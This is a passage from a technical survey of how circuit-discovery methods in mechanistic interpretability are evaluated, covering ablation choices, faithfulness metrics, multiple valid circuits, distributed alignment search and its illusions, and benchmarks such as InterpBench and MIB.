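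Zero ablation also gave misleading results for single nodes. In eight of the 16 networks, at least one node outside the circuit had an effect of 0.01 or more. The worst case was the network that compares opening and closing tokens, where zeroing one outside node changed every output. In the spam network, zeroing the circuit's own component changed nothing, while zeroing one of the outside nodes changed 10% of the outputs, so someone relying on this test would have picked the wrong node.

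There are three candidate explanations: a strict output tolerance, unnatural activations and an imperfect answer key.

The tolerance matters for the two tasks with numerical outputs, where Gupta and colleagues counted any change of 0.05 or more as an error. They also tried looser tolerances for `frac_prevs`, and accuracy under mean ablation rose from about 0% to 28.9% with a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% with 0.25 and 98.9% with 0.5. These figures are less dramatic than the 0% in the table, but the correct output is a fraction between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 0.5 would score 100% at the loosest tolerance. Most outputs changed by between 0.1 and 0.5. The tolerance can't explain the losses on the other 14 tasks, where the network chooses from a fixed set of answers and only a change of answer counts as an error.

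Unnatural activations better explain the large effects of some outside nodes under zero ablation. SIIT lets outside components supply constants, and setting a constant to zero can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside nodes with large effects under zero ablation had small and stable activations. Among the exceptions, they singled out the last MLP block in the network that counts words by length, and they do not understand its role.

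The losses under mean ablation are harder to explain this way. If the output of a component outside the circuit is constant, replacing it with its mean changes nothing. The losses suggest that some of these outputs vary with the input, or that the averaging combined token positions where they have different constant values.

The nodes outside the circuit seem to have small individual effects that add up to a large one. When Gupta and colleagues replaced one outside node at a time with its average, the largest effect in the copying network was 0.01, yet replacing all of them reduced accuracy by 37%. The network for `frac_prevs` has eight components outside the circuit. Each could shift the output by just under 0.05 without counting as an effect, so together they could shift it by almost 0.4, about the size of the errors Gupta and colleagues observed. SIIT trained these 16 networks by swapping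 only one outside component at a time, which did nothing to prevent small effects from adding up.

The answer keys therefore probably identify the most important components correctly, but the other components probably have some effect too. A more direct test would replace the activations of all the outside nodes with their activations on a single other valid input. If accuracy stayed near 100%, the averages would have caused the earlier drop in accuracy. If it fell, the answer key would be incomplete. The later InterpBench networks should do better on this test, because their training swapped many outside components at once.

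### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

The results above depend on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists this as one of six choices a researcher has to make.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP blocks; separate queries, keys and values; neurons |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
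| Replacement value | Zero, an average, another input's activation, or noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Noising or denoising |
| Set of components | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two of the seven had made all the same choices.

The last two choices determine what counts as success. The usual test of faithfulness is to noise everything outside the circuit, which should leave performance intact. Noising the circuit itself should destroy performance, and if it doesn't, something outside the circuit can also do the task. Denoising the circuit on a corrupted input should restore performance. This test is more lenient than the usual one, because clean information can leave the circuit's nodes through edges that aren't part of the circuit. Denoising everything outside the circuit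 should leave the network unable to do the task.

Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation method for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole nodes at specific token positions and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated edges at specific positions, the method that best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Resampling instead of averaging also lowered it, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues suggest that such scores would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

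Easily overlooked details also affected the score. It rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it depended on which of the two names came first. It also depended on whether averaging across prompts came before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. If the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, with an average of 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower and more stable scores.

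The replacement value can also change the baseline, which is the model's accuracy when every component is replaced. Miller and colleagues tested a model with 2.8 billion parameters on naming a famous player's sport, and considered only three possible sports. When every component was set to its average, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When the activations came from another player's prompt instead, it was never right, because the other player always played a different sport. The normalised formula corrects for this difference by scoring the baseline as zero, but a raw percentage does not.

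A network compiled with Tracr to compute the share of "x" tokens shows most clearly why these choices matter. The reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used for it includes the position-only edge, which resampling can't reveal. Miller and colleagues argue that this reference didn't match the test, because under resampling a circuit without the edge does the task perfectly. When they removed such edges from the reference circuits for this network and for one that reverses lists, ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all recovered the circuits perfectly.

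They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher has also chosen the ablation and the metric. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the network output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names.

This is a good argument for stating the ablation alongside the answer key, but it has a drawback. If researchers delete from the key every edge that their chosen ablation can't detect, they make it easier for methods that use this ablation to score perfectly. The compiled head does need the positions, because without them it would average over the wrong tokens. A shorter key correctly identifies which edges carry information that differs between inputs, but it leaves out part of how the network computes its answer. Publishing both keys, each labelled with the ablation it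 assumes, would let readers see whether a method failed at its own task or at a different one.

### Averages and worst cases

Most faithfulness scores are averages over many inputs, and an average can look good while individual results are poor. A circuit that recovers 50% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 150% on the other half averages 100%, but doesn't match the full network on any prompt.

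Miller and colleagues found a similar spread in faithfulness scores for the IOI circuit. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers probably come from prompts on which the full network's logit difference is close to zero, so they are weak evidence about the circuit. The spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues recommend testing circuits on the worst case as well as the average.

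In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) look for the inputs on which a published circuit's output differs most from the full network's. They measure the difference with KL divergence, which avoids dividing by a small logit difference. The circuits for IOI and for completing Python documentation sometimes behaved very differently from the full network, even on ordinary inputs from the task.

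On a language model, the worst case a researcher finds depends on how many inputs they try, since a larger sample is more likely to contain one on which the circuit does very badly. Comparing circuits fairly therefore requires using the same inputs for each, or a fixed percentile such as the worst 1%. Small compiled networks avoid this problem because a researcher can run every pair of clean and corrupted inputs and find the true worst case. For example, the version of `frac_prevs` with four letters and up to four tokens has 256 full-length inputs, which make 65,536 pairs.

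## When more than one explanation passes the test

Researchers who score a discovery method against an answer key assume that each network has one correct circuit. The people who built the network know which circuit they put there, but the method uses only weights and activations. If several circuits fit these equally well, the method has no way to identify the one in the key, and its score depends partly on luck.

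Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asking whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards. In the small networks they searched, they almost always found more than one that did.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

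The function XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This network computes it with four hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, a+b) \qquad h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1) \qquad h_3 = \max(0, a-b) \qquad h_4 = \max(0, b-a)$$

$$y = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$$

The answer is 1 if *y* is above 0.5. The first two neurons together compute "at least one input, but not both". The last two compute "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Each pair contributes 1 when the answer is 1 and 0 otherwise, so *y* is always 2 or 0. Each neuron has two incoming edges and one outgoing edge, so the network has 12 edges in all.

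Suppose we test a circuit by deleting everything outside it. Either pair of neurons alone then gives the correct output for all four inputs. Each of the four neurons can be absent, or it can keep its output and one or both of its inputs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 candidate circuits, of which 30 pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single out one, because the two pairs tie at six edges each and use different algorithms.

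Testing more inputs doesn't show which pair is more faithful either, because the result depends on which inputs the researcher adds. At *a* = *b* = 0.5, the full network and the first pair output 1, while the second pair outputs 0. At *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the full network and the second pair output 1, while the first pair outputs 0.

If we resample the removed edges instead of deleting them, only the full 12-edge network passes. A missing pair can then contribute 1 when it should contribute nothing, and leaving out even one edge causes an error on at least one of the 16 combinations of clean and corrupted inputs. The number of valid circuits therefore depends on both the network and the test.

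Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, then tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers. This count overstates the number of real alternatives, because it includes the full network and probably many circuits that add useless edges to a smaller one. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

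The researchers also checked whether the problem disappears in a larger network by training one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by narrow layers of three neurons each. The narrow part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Combining any of these with the intact first part gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

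Training networks to compute several logic functions in parallel reduced the ambiguity. The number of explanations per function fell significantly as the number of functions increased to four, then showed no clear change. Networks trained on a single task may therefore be an especially ambiguous case.

### One circuit, several algorithms

More than one algorithm may describe the same circuit. In the example, the first pair of neurons gives the output *h*₁ − 2*h*₂. To read an algorithm off it, we label each neuron's values as true or false. If we call *h*₁ true when it is above 0.5, then *h*₁ computes OR and *h*₂ computes AND.

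AND can't be true when OR is false, so only three combinations of these labels ever occur. The final step could be either "OR and not AND" or "OR differs from AND", since the two rules disagree only on the combination that never occurs.

An interchange intervention can create that combination. If we run the network on (1, 1) but take *h*₁ from (0, 0), the output is −2, so the answer is 0. The first rule predicts this and the second predicts 1. Swapping each neuron across all 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 swaps, and the second rule fails on two of them.

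In their XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found an average of 536 readings for each of the 85 circuits, or about 45,500 in total. They required only that a reading fit the activations that occur on real inputs, so some of these readings probably differ as the two rules above do. For another network, they list all 24 readings of one circuit, and several differ only in the final step.

A second search did use interchange interventions, and its results are harder to dismiss. The researchers started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables on every swap. In the XOR network, both algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. In another network of the same size, they tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and four fitted. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 in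 networks with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network, which seems too strict. If one neuron copies another, both can hold the same variable, and an explanation that names either is correct. Two different algorithms that both pass every swap are a real problem, though, because the usual test cannot distinguish them.

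### Circuits that change with the inputs

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a discovery method several times and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using ACDC on five openly released Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

In the copying task, the model receives five words followed by a target word and ten distractors. It then receives the first five words again and has to predict the target. The researchers kept the task fixed but varied how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, and drew three separate samples for each, which gave 75 circuits.

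The circuits appeared only slightly specialised for word frequency. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared more edges than two from different bands in all five models, and the circuits for rare words were larger in four of them. In the largest model, the average overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation between circuits was also present within a single band.

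It also made little difference to how the circuits performed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample from the same band, its accuracy barely changed. They then added the edges found in only one band to the edges shared by all five conditions. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the added edges came from. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the edges shared by all five lacked.

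To check that their test could detect a functional difference, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the correct response was to copy from the prompt. After another, it was to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Direct ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers acknowledge that this control didn't test whether ACDC recovers the true edges.

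The 75 circuits might vary because ACDC makes unstable choices, because several subgraphs do equally well, or because the model contains independent routes to the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues found direct support for the first two explanations but not the third. Testing the third would require ablating several circuits together. A network with a known circuit could help, because its builder can include or omit a second route and compare how much the discovered circuits vary.

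### Testing nodes or edges

A researcher who tests circuits less strictly will miss much of this variation. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges in the circuit carry clean activations. Node-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, is less strict because it keeps all of a component's outgoing edges clean if at least one of them is in the circuit.

In the compiled program `frac_prevs`, the true circuit has five edges, which start from the embedding, the first MLP block and the second attention head. Of the network's 23 edges, 16 start from these three nodes. A node-level test of the five-edge circuit therefore leaves all 16 clean, including 11 that are not in the circuit.

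Suppose a method wrongly replaces the edge from the MLP block to the head's values with an edge from the MLP block directly to the output. The resulting circuit fails the edge-level test, because the head averages corrupted values. But it passes the node-level test, because the same 16 edges as before stay clean, including the one the method missed.

On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions at both edge level and node level. Accuracy was 0.22 higher at node level in the smallest model and 0.85 higher in the largest, where it rose from about 0.12 to about 0.97. The complete circuits reached 0.88 at edge level, so node-level evaluation made an incomplete circuit look better than a complete one.

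Node-level evaluation is reasonable if the claim is only about which components matter. Such a claim may be more appropriate than one about edges for InterpBench networks, because their training constrained whole heads and MLP blocks. But a high node-level score is not evidence that the listed edges are right.

### Searching for the variables of an algorithm

A circuit's components may also be the wrong units for describing an algorithm, because one variable can be spread over many neurons and one neuron can contribute to several variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for variables in directions of activation space rather than in individual neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Many of them had also worked on interchange intervention training.

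The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of dimensions *k*. DAS then learns a rotation *R* of the activations at that place. To swap the variable, it rotates the activations from the base and source inputs, takes the first *k* coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back:

$$h \leftarrow R^{-1}\big[(I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

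Here *P* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts only *R*, so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The main difference from interchange intervention training is that the network's weights stay frozen instead of being changed to fit the algorithm.

The score is again interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The swaps are now made in a rotated subspace.

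A small network with hand-set weights shows why the rotation matters. It computes AND, and its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which is right for all four inputs. When the first neuron is swapped with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm outputs "true", but the network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false". The network and the algorithm disagree on two of the 32 swaps, so the IIA is 93.75%. Rotating back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to *x*₁ and *x*₂, and swapping these instead raises the IIA to 100%.

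This is the only network in the DAS paper's main experiments and examples whose algorithm was known by construction. Geiger and colleagues supplied the rotation, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't test whether the search can find the rotation.

Their other two tests used trained networks, where they compared several candidate algorithms. In one, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, that is, whether (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). For an algorithm that computes both equalities, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60. For an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 0.5, so DAS did not fit every algorithm it was given.

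The other network was BERT, an older language model, trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, for an algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". But the researchers then searched inside the second variable's subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into one part that identified the first word and one that identified the second. The network had stored the two words together, so the perfect IIA did not show that it had worked out the relation between them.

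Both sets of scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train DAS's rotations, so they may be somewhat too high.

With DAS, the researcher must fix *k* in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used Boundless DAS to look for the information that distinguishes rare words from common ones, and found it in 12 to 32 dimensions of the residual stream.

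### A direction that works for the wrong reason

DAS finds directions that change the output in the right way when swapped. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a direction need not be one the network uses. Their simplest example copies a number *x* to the output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

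The third unit carries the signal. The first also holds *x*, but nothing downstream uses it. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero.

With 3 as the base and 7 as the source, swapping the third unit gives the correct output, 7. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units also gives 7, even though those units play no part in the normal computation. The two inputs differ along this direction only because of the first unit, but the swap spreads the difference over both units. The hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

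The example also has an identifiability problem. If *w*₁ = (1, 0, 1) holds the weights into the hidden units and *w*₂ = (0, 2, 1) the weights out of them, swapping along a direction *v* of length 1 changes the output by

$$(v \cdot w_1)(v \cdot w_2)(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

Any direction for which the first two factors multiply to 1 gives a perfect swap, and there are infinitely many such directions in three dimensions. The output alone therefore gives a search no basis for choosing the third unit over the others.

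Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They looked for the direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, using pairs of sentences that differ only in that order. A successful swap should make the model give the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, a higher probability than the correct one. They ran DAS on the hidden layer of an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute much to the circuit, and on the residual stream just after that block.

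| What is swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, even though swapping the entire layer slightly helped the model. The layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect anything downstream. If the direction carried the signal, removing its component in those dimensions should have made no difference, but most of the effect vanished. This suggests that the swap had activated a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual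 stream kept most of its effect under a similar test.

Some of the researchers behind DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply was that such an explanation is still useful because it lets people predict and control the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three hidden units in their simplest example puts the "illusory" direction in the place of the faithful one, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which is the real signal. But they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

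Whether the objection matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to steer the output can use any direction that works. In a circuit benchmark, the goal is to identify the components the network uses, so a direction in an otherwise unimportant MLP layer is a false positive. Researchers could test for this directly in networks with known circuits by running DAS inside components outside the circuit and counting how often it finds an effect. InterpBench networks suit this test because SIIT penalised only swaps of whole components, so opposing directions inside a component could still cancel.

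### When the map does the work

The results depend on restricting the maps to rotations, which are a limited family. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues argue that unrestricted non-linear maps can align almost any network with almost any algorithm.

XOR again gives a simple case. Suppose a hidden layer merely stores the two inputs *a* and *b*, and later layers do all the work. Consider the false hypothesis that this layer has already computed the answer. To test it, we recode the layer's activations as

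$$(a,\ b) \rightarrow (v,\ b), \qquad v = a \text{ XOR } b$$

This loses no information, because *a* is *v* XOR *b*. If we swap *v* with (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, *v* becomes 1 and *b* stays 0, which converts back to the activations (1, 0). The later layers compute XOR and output 1, the source's answer. The same happens for every pair of inputs, because the map computes XOR and the later layers compute it again, so the false hypothesis gets an IIA of 100%.

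A single direction can't do this because it would have to take one value on (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a different value on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is impossible in a plane. Limiting the map to rotations therefore prevents the trick here.

The trick works in more cases if different inputs produce different activations and the later layers can produce every answer the algorithm requires. The map can then send each combination of a swapped variable and a base input to an activation that gives the required answer, even if the network never computed the variable.

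Even rotations can sometimes give misleading results. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as evidence that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That is fair for the small networks, but the larger ones suggest that when DAS has enough dimensions to search, the rotation it finds can supply part of the algorithm.

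Researchers still need to restrict the map when they know the algorithm, but that knowledge can justify the restriction. Tracr gives every variable its own directions, so looking for directions in a compiled network is correct by construction. In an SIIT network, researchers know which head holds a variable but not how the head encodes it. In either case, they should also run the same search with algorithms known to be wrong, and on a network with random weights. A high IIA for the right algorithm means little if these controls score nearly as well.

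### Three meanings of ground truth

"Ground truth" can mean the circuit the builder put in, the class of all circuits that pass a test, or the smallest circuit that passes. The choice can matter a lot, for example when a method run on the four-neuron XOR network returns only the first pair of neurons and its six edges.

| Meaning of ground truth | Correct answer | Result for the first pair |
|---|---|---|
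| The circuit by construction | All 12 edges | Precision 1, recall 0.5 |
| Any circuit that passes, with deletion | Any of 30 circuits | Correct |
| Any circuit that passes, with resampling | All 12 edges | Incomplete |
| The smallest circuit that passes, with deletion | Either pair | Correct |

The circuit by construction is the best default for compiled networks because it doesn't depend on an ablation or a choice of inputs, and it includes the network's redundant parts. It is less reliable for networks trained with SIIT, since training may have left some of the computation outside that circuit.

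Accepting any circuit in the equivalent class is fairer to a method that was required only to reproduce behaviour. But the class can be listed in full only for tiny networks, and it needs a size limit because it always includes the full network, so a method could otherwise pass by returning everything. Accepting only the smallest passing circuit sets that limit and is close to what many discovery methods search for, but several circuits may tie for smallest, and this choice leaves out redundancy by design.

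A researcher can score a method against the constructed circuit and test each returned circuit that differs from it, at edge level and with the ablation the method used. If the returned circuit fails, the method made an error. If it passes, the method found another valid circuit or part of a redundant one, and the researcher should count this result separately from errors. Repeating the search on fresh samples of inputs shows whether the difference is stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.

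## Whether benchmark results carry over to large language models

Researchers test methods on small networks with known circuits to learn which methods to trust on large language models. This approach relies on at least one of three claims. The first is that the test networks resemble networks trained in the ordinary way. The second is that methods rank in the same order on the test networks and on language models. The third, and weakest, is that a method that fails on a small test network will also fail on a large language model, even if success on the small network does not carry over.

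### How closely the test networks resemble trained ones

Gupta and colleagues compared compiled, IIT and SIIT networks with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. They measured how similar the networks' weights were and how similarly the networks behaved after pruning.

To compare the weights, the researchers made histograms for `frac_prevs` and calculated the KL divergence between them, which is 0 when the histograms are identical. To compare behaviour, they ran ACDC at many thresholds, replaced the activation of each rejected node with the node's average activation, and recorded the resulting accuracy. They then correlated these accuracies with those of the ordinarily trained network.

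| Network | Divergence from ordinary weights, one task | Correlation with ordinary network after pruning, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Plain IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

SIIT networks are closer to ordinary ones than compiled networks are. On a larger sample of 11 tasks, they also consistently correlated more strongly with ordinary networks than Tracr networks did. But both measures are weak tests of realism. A histogram records how common each size of weight is but not where the weights are, so shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would destroy the computation without changing the histogram.

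The correlation has a similar limitation because it does not reflect the size of the changes. Suppose an ordinary network's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, 60% and 40% as the threshold rises, while a test network's falls from 100% to 95%, 90% and 85%. The correlation is 1, although pruning damages the ordinary network much more. Accuracy also tends to fall in any network as ACDC removes more of it, so even very different networks should correlate to some degree. The compiled networks' correlation of 0.57 is therefore a better baseline than zero.

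Plain IIT networks came slightly closer to ordinary ones than SIIT networks on both measures. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because IIT leaves the components outside the circuit unrestricted, but they consider the differences too small to support substantial claims. If the difference is real, SIIT gives up some realism to make the known circuit reliable, because its strictness loss suppresses those outside components and ordinary training does not. IIT is still unsuitable for a benchmark, since its networks do much of their computation outside the supposed circuit.

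The networks in this comparison also differ from those released in the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues gave the SIIT and ordinary networks the same architecture as the compiled transformer, to avoid distortions from extra edges. The released networks have more heads outside the circuit for the strictness loss to suppress, so these scores may overstate how realistic they are.

More importantly, the ordinary networks were small transformers trained on one task, so even a perfect match would not show that the test networks resemble language models. On the IOI task, which allows a more direct comparison, swapping a single node of the circuit changes the answer far more often in InterpBench's network than in GPT-2 small. Part of this gap may come from errors in the published circuit, but redundancy in GPT-2 small probably accounts for much of it. The circuit is therefore far easier to find in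 the test network by testing one component at a time.

### Rankings on known circuits and on language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) provides the best available evidence on rankings. Mueller and colleagues tested circuit-discovery methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks were IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and harder sets of school science questions. They used only the 11 pairs of model and task in which the model could do the task reasonably well.

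Their "InterpBench" scores come from a single network with a known IOI circuit that they trained themselves, not from the 86-network collection. Training this network with SIIT took 70 hours on one H100 graphics card.

The table shows edge AUROC on this network (higher is better) and CMD averaged over the tasks for each language model (lower is better). A dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

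| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen 2.5 | CMD, Gemma 2 | CMD, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activation space | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.12 | – | – |
| EAP, corrupted activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
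| EAP-IG, input space | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Neuron-level EAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Neuron-level EAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Exhaustive edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.43 | – | – |

Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over edges. Optimal ablation replaces activations with a fixed vector, trained to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. The neuron-level methods score individual dimensions of a component's output instead of edges.

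The methods' rankings on the known circuit and on CMD agree only loosely. For the seven methods with scores on all 11 pairs of model and task, the rank correlation between the two is positive for every pair, with a median of about 0.6. Most of this agreement comes from the two neuron-level methods, which do poorly almost everywhere. Without them, the median falls to about 0.3. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the neuron-level methods have poor CMD because each selected node counts as many edges, so these results may partly reflect how circuit size is measured.

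The rankings of the seven methods agree much more closely from one language model or task to another, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between pairs of the 11 CMD rankings. The lower agreement between the known-circuit network and the language models could mean that the known circuit is a poor guide, or it could come from comparing AUROC with CMD, since Mueller and colleagues did not report CMD for the known-circuit network. Measuring CMD on both would separate the two explanations.

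Some disagreements between results on the known circuit and on language models are large enough to matter in practice. Mueller and colleagues judge input-space EAP-IG the best method overall on language models, but on the known circuit it only ties for sixth with information flow routes. On IOI in Llama 3.1, input-space EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.01, while information flow routes has a CMD of 0.83, worse than random. Activation-space EAP-IG has the best AUROC on the known circuit and does well on most of the language-model tasks, but on the harder science questions in Llama 3.1 its CMD is 0.37, about twice that of plain EAP.

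CPR, which is higher for circuits that strongly favour the correct answer, ranks the methods differently. EAP with mean ablation comes second on the known circuit, but its CPR on GPT-2 small is 0.29, barely above the 0.25 of random circuits. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, the two neuron-level methods score highest, at 1.87 and 1.69, while input-space EAP-IG scores 1.05.

These AUROC scores come from one circuit, so small differences between them mean little. The random control scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests that gaps of several hundredths may be noise. The answer key may also include edges to heads that the trained network does not use, if the new network assigns each step of the algorithm to a whole layer, as the original InterpBench IOI network does.

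A comparison with the full InterpBench collection would be better, but its main evaluation shares few methods with MIB. ACDC, which had the highest median there, has no MIB score, and neither does subnetwork probing. Only plain EAP and some version of EAP-IG appear in both. EAP-IG did better than EAP in both evaluations on InterpBench, although the margin in the 2026 rerun was small. On language models, input-space EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP for all 11 pairs, but on CMD it is better for four, worse for three and tied for four. The activation-space version has a higher CPR than EAP for only seven of the 11. The results show some agreement, but comparing two methods provides little evidence about whether a whole ranking carries over.

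### New methods without a known-circuit score

MIB was also the basis for a public competition in 2025, to which three teams submitted eight circuit-discovery methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another found that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on some samples of the data and negative on others, and removed the edges whose sign was unstable. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of individual edges.

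Several submissions matched or beat the earlier methods, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* does not report how well any of them recovered a known circuit. The measured improvements are therefore in how well the chosen edges reproduce the model's output, and they might come from finding more of the true edges or from something else.

The results also show that a method can succeed on one ordinary language model and do poorly on another. On IOI, the path-scoring method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen 2.5, where random circuits score 0.72. Exhaustive edge patching scored 0.02 and 0.49 on the same two models. Even if a test network matched GPT-2 small perfectly, success on it might not carry over to a larger model such as Qwen 2.5, which is itself tiny by current standards.

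Small gains in the competition are also hard to interpret because the methods may not all have been scored on the same test set. The results table lists every score as coming from a private test set, but the rows for the earlier methods match the public-test scores in the original MIB paper. The choice of test set can change how methods compare. For Llama 3.1 on the easier science questions, plain EAP and input-space EAP-IG both had a CMD of 0.11 on the public set, but on the private set plain EAP scored 0.20 and input-space EAP-IG scored 0.10 (lower is better).

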